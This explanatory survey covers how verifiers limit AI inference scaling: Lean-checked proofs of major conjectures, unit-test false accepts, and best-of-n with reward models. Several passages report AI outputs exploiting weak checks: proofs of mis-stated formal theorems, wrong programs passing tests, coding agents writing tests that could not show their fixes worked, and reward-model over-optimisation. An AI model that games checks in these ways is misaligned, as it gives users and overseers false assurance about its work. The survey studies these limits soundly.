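AlphaProof and h1 use Lean to guide the search from the first step. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements still marked as open in a public collection of formal conjectures, and it settled eight. One concerned how fast a quantity grows in a problem about unavoidable patterns in two-coloured sequences of numbers. Another concerned whether a certain highly entangled quantum state exists.

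In other cases, the formal version came after the informal proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that made progress on an Erdős problem about greatest common divisors. Mathematicians had known that a certain quantity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/2}$ and at most as fast as $n^{2/3}$, and the system determined the exponent. Human experts verified the proof, and a separate coding agent translated its main ingredients into Lean. Another DeepMind agent solved a problem from 1980 about when an infinite sum is irrational. The LeanMarathon system then turned the paper with the solution into 8,513 lines of Lean.

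The role of formal checking is less clear for the best-known results. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI released another within four hours. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in plus and minus signs. Fast methods exist for the determinant, but the theorem implies that, over ordinary numbers, no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

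Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's formal version has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies' models used Lean during the search or only to confirm a finished proof. If they used it only to confirm the proof, the models had to judge their own arguments until they had one worth translating.

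OpenAI's construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, also comes with a Lean proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Here too, it is unclear whether Lean guided the search. The same is unclear for OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and for the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Moalla and colleagues note that the Navier–Stokes work involved about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours. 张 (2026) mentions the Riemann hypothesis proof in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

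### Errors in the formal statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this theorem is the one its author had in mind. Along with its eight solutions, h1 found several short disproofs of famous conjectures that were not disproofs at all. In the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, for instance, a human contributor had left out an assumption, and without it the statement was false. (The conjecture itself is a theorem.)

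An extensive search makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose two of a hundred formal conjectures are easy to settle because they lack an assumption. A system that tries all hundred will probably settle those two first, and they will make up a large share of its successes. The verifier will have accepted no invalid proofs, but some of the results will still be wrong answers to the questions people asked.

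Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several meanings. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another. The statement remains open for a third meaning.

Checking a statement takes human time, but only once per problem, however many attempts follow, so it limits the use of inference compute much less than reading every proof would. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that a program had translated for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Some theorems need much more care. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills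 theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones on 3 November, and had reported on the submission by 25 November. They consider the choice of theorem a harder question, for a problem of this kind, than whether the proof is valid.

### Importance and understanding

A correct proof of the intended theorem may still be of little interest. Bloom has criticised using his website's problems to measure AI progress, because many that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including a famous conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Choosing the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* took what he calls a personal and subjective judgement, which Lean cannot provide.

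A formal proof also doesn't have to be one that people can learn from. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a quantum computing theorem that OpenAI has now proved in full. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct, partly because of the reported Lean version, but finds the document that sets out the model's reasoning opaque and expects to need time to digest the proof.

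In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and teach. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than people can turn them into shared knowledge. They also object to rushed announcements that fail to cite earlier work, a fault that Douglas and colleagues found in the Yang–Mills submission.

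The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he argues that many mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to do so, and that this attitude is as legitimate as the opposite one. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by the website Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully absorbed, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on.

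Nguyen's argument works well for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, such as an engineer relying on a guarantee about an algorithm, but it is less convincing for a student who needs the idea behind one theorem to try to prove the next. In the other response on the same page, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding is the point, but doubts that AI companies are the main culprits. Universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward.

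## Unit tests, which let some wrong programs through

Few programs come with a formal proof that they are correct. Programmers usually rely on unit tests, each of which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of tests often runs in seconds, so a system can check thousands of candidate programs. But passing shows only that a program works on the tested inputs.

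*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes an exercise that asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also cuts off everything after the decimal point, so that 2.5 becomes 2. The function passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

### Short and extended test suites

The exercise comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and a similar set, MBPP, to measure how far false accepts limit repeated sampling. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They used the original tests as the verifier and extended tests, which other researchers had already written for both sets, to decide which programs were correct. If they had also graded with the original tests, every false accept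 would have counted as a success.

If a model samples without limit and submits a program that passes the unit tests, its accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so they can't match GPT-4o however many programs they sample.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right. Some programs had plain logical errors, some failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and others were too slow on large inputs. Not all of these failures are clear mistakes, since some exercises don't specify what to do with an empty list. The extended tests also had bugs, and the researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed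 the original tests failed the extended ones.

Most of the tested models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Vicuna, date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such short exercises, so the comparisons are out of date, but the limit follows from arithmetic that applies to any model.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt at a given problem is right, $t$ the chance that a right answer passes the tests, and $f$ the chance that a wrong answer passes. An attempt is right and passes with probability $a = tp$. It passes, right or wrong, with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$.

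Suppose the system makes up to $N$ independent attempts and submits the first one that passes. For the $k$-th attempt to succeed, the tests must reject the first $k-1$ attempts, and the $k$-th must be right and pass. This has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding up these probabilities gives the formula that Iyengar derives for the chance of submitting a right answer:

$$S_N = a\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

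Choosing at random among all the answers that pass gives the same result. As $N$ grows, $(1-s)^N$ shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches the accuracy ceiling $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right.

Suppose that right answers always pass ($t = 1$) and that 5% of wrong ones also pass ($f = 0.05$). The table shows the ceiling for problems of different difficulty, and the highest false accept rate that would allow a 90% ceiling.

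| Chance that one attempt is right | Ceiling with 5% false accepts | False accept rate needed for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 11% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.011% |

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time can reach 89.6% accuracy with unlimited attempts, slightly below a stronger model that is right 90% of the time in one attempt. If the weaker model solves the problem only 1% of the time, it can reach at most 16.8%.

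It is easier to see why hard problems suffer most by using odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Passing the tests multiplies the odds by $t/f$:

$$\frac{\text{right among accepted}}{\text{wrong among accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

Here the tests multiply the odds by 20, however hard the problem is. On a problem the model solves half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, which is good enough for many purposes. On a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:50. A perfect verifier has $f = 0$, so it can raise the odds without limit.

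The trade between training and inference compute would also be worth most on hard problems. If a small model already solves a problem half the time, a larger model can add little. If the small model solves it once in a thousand attempts, a perfect verifier would let it make up for a large difference in training with several thousand attempts. But if the tests accept 5% of wrong answers, nearly all the answers that pass on such a problem are wrong. After 60 attempts, the system has about a 95% chance of having found an answer that passes, and further attempts hardly change the result. A false accept rate of $f$ limits useful sampling on hard problems to a few times $1/f$ attempts, which is fewer than 100 when $f$ is 5%.

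As with coverage, an average success rate can mislead. If a model solves half of a benchmark's problems 59% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 30%. A 30% success rate on every problem would give a ceiling of 89.6%, but the ceilings for the two halves are 96.6% and 16.8%, so the overall ceiling is about 57%.

Tests that reject right answers also lower the ceiling. OpenAI warns that tests from real software projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. With a proof checker, rejecting right answers only means more attempts, but with tests it also gives wrong answers more chances to pass first. In the example with $p$ = 30%, halving $t$ lowers the ceiling from 89.6% to 81.1%, the same as doubling $f$ would.

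### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The false accept rate depends on the model as well as the tests. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97). A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are usually nearly right, while a weak model's often fail on any input.

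This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, its ceiling is 97%, because it writes so few wrong programs. A model that is right 10% of the time has a ceiling of 88%, even if only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass.

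For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had collected, so the agreement between the two papers is not fully independent. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, the competition problems that Brown and colleagues used. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from three Llama and Gemma models, first on the few tests published with each problem and then on the full suite. Again, the more accurate the model, the larger the share of its wrong programs that passed the published tests. A developer therefore can't measure the false accept rate with one model and assume it holds for a better one.

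### When a wrong program does harm

So far, a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In practice it is often worse, because someone may deploy it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted 0 if nothing passed within the allowed number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With larger penalties, it was sometimes zero. These figures include no penalty for computation.

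The tenth attempt at a given problem is as likely to be right as the first. But the problem's difficulty is usually unknown, and each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being right on the 58% of tasks that are easy for the model, and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, assuming the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

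| Attempt | Right program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 13% | 22% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a right one, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to yield a wrong program than a right one. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is more than about five times the benefit, the system should not try at all.

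The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, false accepts rose much more slowly with further attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong program would do little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The harm a wrong program does depends on its use. A bug in a script that someone runs once may not matter, while a bug in a login system may let in an attacker.

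### Changes to real software

HumanEval's exercises are far simpler than most professional programming. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 issues from real projects, is closer to it, and its tests come from those projects. The developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so they had little reason to test for all the other ways a fix might go wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stronger tests for the benchmark. The 30 best systems of late 2025 had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one case, a change had to give another program a database password as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 changes passed even though they would fail if the password were a number.

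Stronger tests can also reject good changes. The researchers checked all 500 issues by hand and found that, for 53 of them, some new tests required details of the original developer's solution. They corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 issues, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 changes, about 15%.

Even a change that works may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The AI-written changes addressed 95 SWE-bench Verified issues in the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing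 which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so part of any rejection rate reflects differences in taste or judgement. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After the correction, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed.

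Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. The ceiling formula doesn't count this second group as wrong, so the ceiling for working code is higher than METR's figures alone suggest. But maintainers who need maintainable code also need a verifier that catches poor style. More sampling may make this problem worse, since Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the tests followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

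METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model made one attempt without feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The newest of the five models is also more than a year old. But METR asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests, which favoured the models.

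Human review doesn't catch everything either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written changes that projects had accepted. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human-written changes in the same projects. When they were accepted, the AI-written changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

### Writing better tests

More tests would catch more wrong programs, but the gain is limited because the tests are far from independent. A wrong program that passes the first ten probably has a bug that only unusual inputs reveal, and another forty similar tests may well miss it too. If each test independently caught 20% of wrong programs, 50 tests would let through only about one in 70,000.

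It therefore helps to aim new tests at likely mistakes. Yu and colleagues first had a model write extra tests, which exposed wrong changes for 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for lines of code that the first batch had not run raised this only to 198. The researchers then had a model write faulty changes that passed all the existing tests, and write new tests to catch them, which raised the number to 251. The process cost about $5 for each issue where it exposed a wrong change. A developer needs to do this only once per issue, just as a formal statement in Lean needs to be checked only once.

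But the method needs a correct solution to start from, which must pass the new tests. A user with an unsolved problem doesn't have one and has to get the tests from somewhere else.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained a model to write both programs and unit tests. They first rewarded tests that a known correct program passed, and later only those that also made a wrong program fail. Only the training required known solutions. On a new problem, the model writes several programs and one test for each. The system then runs every program on all the tests and submits the program that passes the most tests.

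The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 24.1% of the programming problems in the TACO set in one attempt. When it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, it solved 35.4%, and adding the tests published with the problems raised this to 39.4%. Training made a large difference. An untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters improved only from 5.6% to 5.8% by using its own tests.

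Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often this method goes wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of generated tests that a correct program would fail. Let $\delta$ be the share that a correct program passes and a given wrong program fails, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If at least one of $N$ programs is right, the $K$ tests are independent and $\delta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then

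$$P(\text{wrong program chosen}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}.$$

With 16 programs and $\delta-\alpha = 0.3$, about 160 tests bring the risk below 1%. With a difference of 0.1, it takes about 1,460. Extra inference compute can therefore improve the verifier as well as produce more candidates, so the ceiling isn't necessarily fixed. But the condition on $\delta$ may not hold. If one wrong program has a bug that the model never tests for, $\delta$ is zero for that program and the guarantee fails, however many tests the model writes. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that one of them has such a bug.

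Unit tests can let wrong programs through when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. If it misreads the task, it may make the same mistake in both. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests tend to check for the kinds of errors that models make and miss many bugs in programs written by people. That gap matters less for repeated sampling, where a model writes all the candidates, but it shows that such tests reflect the habits of the model that wrote them.

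In everyday use, coding agents (models that program on their own) often write tests that check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 pieces of test code from five agents and found that 80.2% had either weak explicit checks on the result or none. However, Banik classified the tests by their wording, and even a test without an explicit check will fail if the program crashes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the problem more directly by examining agents' fixes for slow software. In 17 of 28 accepted fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

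### Small budgets

With only a few attempts, an imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one. The table compares a perfect verifier with tests that pass 5% of wrong answers, where both pass every right answer.

| Attempts | 30% chance per attempt: tests | 30% chance per attempt: perfect verifier | 1% chance per attempt: tests | 1% chance per attempt: perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
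| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 16.8% | 63% |

A false accept does harm only if it replaces a right answer that the system would otherwise have submitted, and three attempts rarely produce both. Iyengar proves that the loss in accuracy, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, is at most $Nf(1-p)$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, $f$ is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right. If one wrong answer in a thousand passes, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point.

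Good tests make larger budgets useful too. In Iyengar's data, the published tests accepted no wrong programs on most CodeContests problems, but accepted many on a few. A planning method divided the budget, measured in answers from the smaller Llama model, among three models. Success rose from 2.9% with a budget of four answers per problem to 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256, with no sign of levelling off. But the three models were weak, and the tests would probably catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes.

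About ten attempts is therefore a reasonable limit for a developer with ordinary tests, provided that a wrong program does little harm. Ten attempts use ten times the inference compute of one, which by Ord's rule of thumb replaces about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude).

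## Reward models and the limits of picking the highest score

Essays, advice, research proposals and most mathematical answers come without formal proofs or tests. For such work, developers often use best-of-n sampling with a reward model, which can score any kind of answer.

### From preferences to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard formula for linking such choices to scores, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

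$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore have no natural pass mark. A system that uses unit tests can report that no answer passed, but best-of-n with a reward model always submits one, even if all the candidates are bad.

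### The expected gain from selection

Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and so do their scores, with a correlation of $r$ between the two. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The quality of an answer is then $r$ times its score plus a random part that has nothing to do with the score. Selection looks only at scores, so the random part of the selected answer averages zero. Reddy and Karmakar use this argument to prove that

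$$\text{expected gain} = r \times E[\text{highest of } N \text{ standard normal draws}].$$

The table shows the expected gain in quality over a single answer, in standard deviations.

| Answers sampled | Perfect score ($r = 1$) | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 |

Even with a perfect score, quality improves slowly as more answers are sampled. Picking the best of ten answers gains 1.54 standard deviations on average, and sampling 9,990 more adds only 2.31. The gain from picking the best of $N$ answers grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, because answers far above the average are extremely rare.

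A weaker score shrinks every gain in proportion to $r$, but the number of extra samples needed to compensate grows much faster. Suppose a larger model's answers are on average one standard deviation better than a smaller model's. With a perfect score, the smaller model can match one answer from the larger model by sampling 4 answers. With $r = 0.5$ it needs 27, and with $r = 0.25$ it needs about 18,000.

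For very large samples, a score with correlation $r$ needs about $N^{1/r^2}$ answers to match a perfect score with $N$. Reddy and Karmakar warn that this formula greatly overestimates the number needed at realistic sample sizes. For $r = 0.5$ and $N = 10$, it gives 10,000 answers, while the exact figure is about 570. But for the same $r$ and $N = 100$, the exact figure is already about 2 million.

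The normal model also helps explain why ordinary correlation predicted the value of LLM judges poorly in Reddy and Karmakar's coding experiments. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale unevenly can change the correlation without changing which answer is picked. When Reddy and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks and used the actual distribution of quality, their predictions of how much of a perfect verifier's benefit a judge would deliver had a median error of about 4%.

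### Rare errors with high scores

In the normal model, more samples always help, if only a little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain why in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected quality of an answer is a fixed fraction of its score, when both are measured from their averages. A higher score therefore predicts a better answer, even though much of the score may be luck.

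This no longer holds if the errors have heavier tails than quality, meaning that very large errors are more common than very good answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 6 even though its quality is average. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.98. But an answer without the flaw almost never scores 6, so a flawed answer is picked whenever the sample contains one. The expected gain in quality rises from 1.52 standard deviations with 10 answers to 2.27 with 100, then falls to 1.19 with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

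A test set of a few hundred ordinary answers would probably contain no flawed answer, so this reward model would look perfect on it, but best-of-n would still find the flaw.

In practice, reward models' flaws are often matters of style. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. In course slides on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the typical result as wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

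### The gold-model experiment

Over-optimisation occurs when selecting harder for a score makes the true quality worse. Measuring it with people would require an enormous number of judgements, because they would have to rate the selected answers at every sample size. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", and treated its scores as true quality. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the gold model.

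To describe how hard best-of-n selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of ordinary ones. For the best of $n$ answers, they calculated it as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

and they defined the distance $d$ as its square root. The distance is 1.18 for 10 answers, 1.90 for 100 and only 3.16 for 60,000. The gain in gold score closely followed

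$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this form using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The first term, $\alpha d$, behaves like the normal model, in which a perfect score gains about $1.3d$ over this range. The second, $\beta d^2$, is the loss from answers that the reward model misjudges. The loss grows faster than the gain, so true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The decline is gradual because $d$ grows slowly with the number of answers. If quality peaks at 100 answers, the formula implies that sampling 10,000 would lose about a quarter of the gain and sampling about 5 million would lose all of it.

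Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. When the researchers replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the answers started out better and gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same distance.

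One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a reward model with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model also scored higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how selection with one model differs from the scores of another, and people's preferences may differ from both.

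Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and, for each reward model, found the sample size, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. The height of the peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost equally well, but either way, collecting more preferences improves quality slowly, as does drawing more samples. Their theory also implies that the number of comparisons and the sample size should grow together, since a large sample helps little if the reward model was trained on few comparisons.

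### When the highest score is a good choice

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much best-of-n can lose in the worst case. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the reward model on ordinary answers (the root of the mean squared error). Apart from constant factors, best-of-n falls short of a chosen standard of quality by at most

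$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Here $C$ measures how rarely the generator produces answers that meet the standard. If the standard is correctness and one attempt in 50 is correct, $C$ is 50. The first term shrinks as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer.

The second term grows because selection can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely as before. If the reward model's worst errors are on answers it scores highly, the mean squared error can grow up to $N$-fold, and the typical error up to $\sqrt{N}$-fold. A typical error of 0.05 on ordinary answers could then become 0.5 on the best of 100. With 400 answers, the possible error covers the whole scale, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

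Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $N$ does nearly as well as any method can, as long as the generator doesn't make any of the desired answers extremely rare compared with the others. Tasks where answers are simply right or wrong meet this condition if the model is right reasonably often. They expect best-of-n to do worse when quality is more finely graded, for example when a proof's reasoning counts as well as its final answer, but they did not test this.

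Setting a threshold on a reward model's score turns it into an accept-or-reject check, like a unit test. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every threshold. *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proves that the shape of this curve determines how accurate best-of-n is on a given question.

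With a large sample, the winning score is very high, so only the strictest thresholds matter. If right answers are 20 times as likely as wrong ones to pass even the strictest thresholds, the accuracy of a model that is right 10% of the time approaches 69% as the sample grows, the same limit as with unit tests that pass 5% of wrong answers. Accuracy with small samples depends on a different part of the ROC curve. Two reward models can therefore perform equally well with 5 answers and very differently with 5,000, and *ROC-n-reroll* proves that small-sample results generally can't predict large-sample ones.

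The same paper compares best-of-n with rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and submits the first to score above a threshold. Rejection sampling is more accurate for the same compute, but both methods approach the same ceiling. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that a method's shortfall depends on the ROC curve and on how well the generator covers good answers.

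At very strict thresholds, wrong answers can even become more likely to pass than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and both are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

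$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover depends on the standard deviation of wrong answers. It is at about 7 answers when that standard deviation is 1.5, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. A small difference in spread therefore decides whether over-optimisation matters in practice. The formula is a rough guide, because it doesn't account for how many of the answers are wrong, and real scores may not stay normally distributed so far from the average.

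Even when picking the highest-scoring answer succeeds given enough attempts, the failure rate falls more slowly with a reward model than with a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failing on a problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Yano and colleagues show that with a reward model it may shrink only as a power law, because each new wrong answer might score higher than the best right one.

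### Search guided by a learned score

A learned score can also guide search by rating partial solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search, which extends only the few highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, with sampling complete solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of learned verifier, a value model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer and a process reward model that judges whether each step is correct.

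With one complete solution per problem, search was clearly ahead. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the process reward model raised the solve rate by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder problems of MATH, it trailed by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model.

To find out why, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, the system had generated valid partial solutions at some step and then discarded all of them. Independent sampling can't fail this way because it discards nothing until the end. Even a verifier that keeps at least one valid path 95% of the time at each step will lose them all in 40% of ten-step searches.

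Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where it should have been most useful. With the value model and the stronger generator, it led by 11.6 points with one solution on the easiest MATH problems but trailed by 3.1 with 32 solutions. On the hardest problems, it led by 7.0 points with one solution and trailed by 23.9 with 32. When the researchers left the hardest problems out of the training data, that lead shrank to 1.2 points and the deficit grew to 32.8. Hard and unfamiliar problems have fewer valid partial solutions, and the verifier is worse at recognising them.

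The comparison matches the two methods by number of complete solutions, not by compute. The search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so one solution from search took roughly as much generation as eight independent samples. At equal compute, search's early lead would be smaller and its later deficit larger. But the comparison also measures coverage, so a user who has no answer key and no reliable way to choose among eight samples may still prefer one solution from search.

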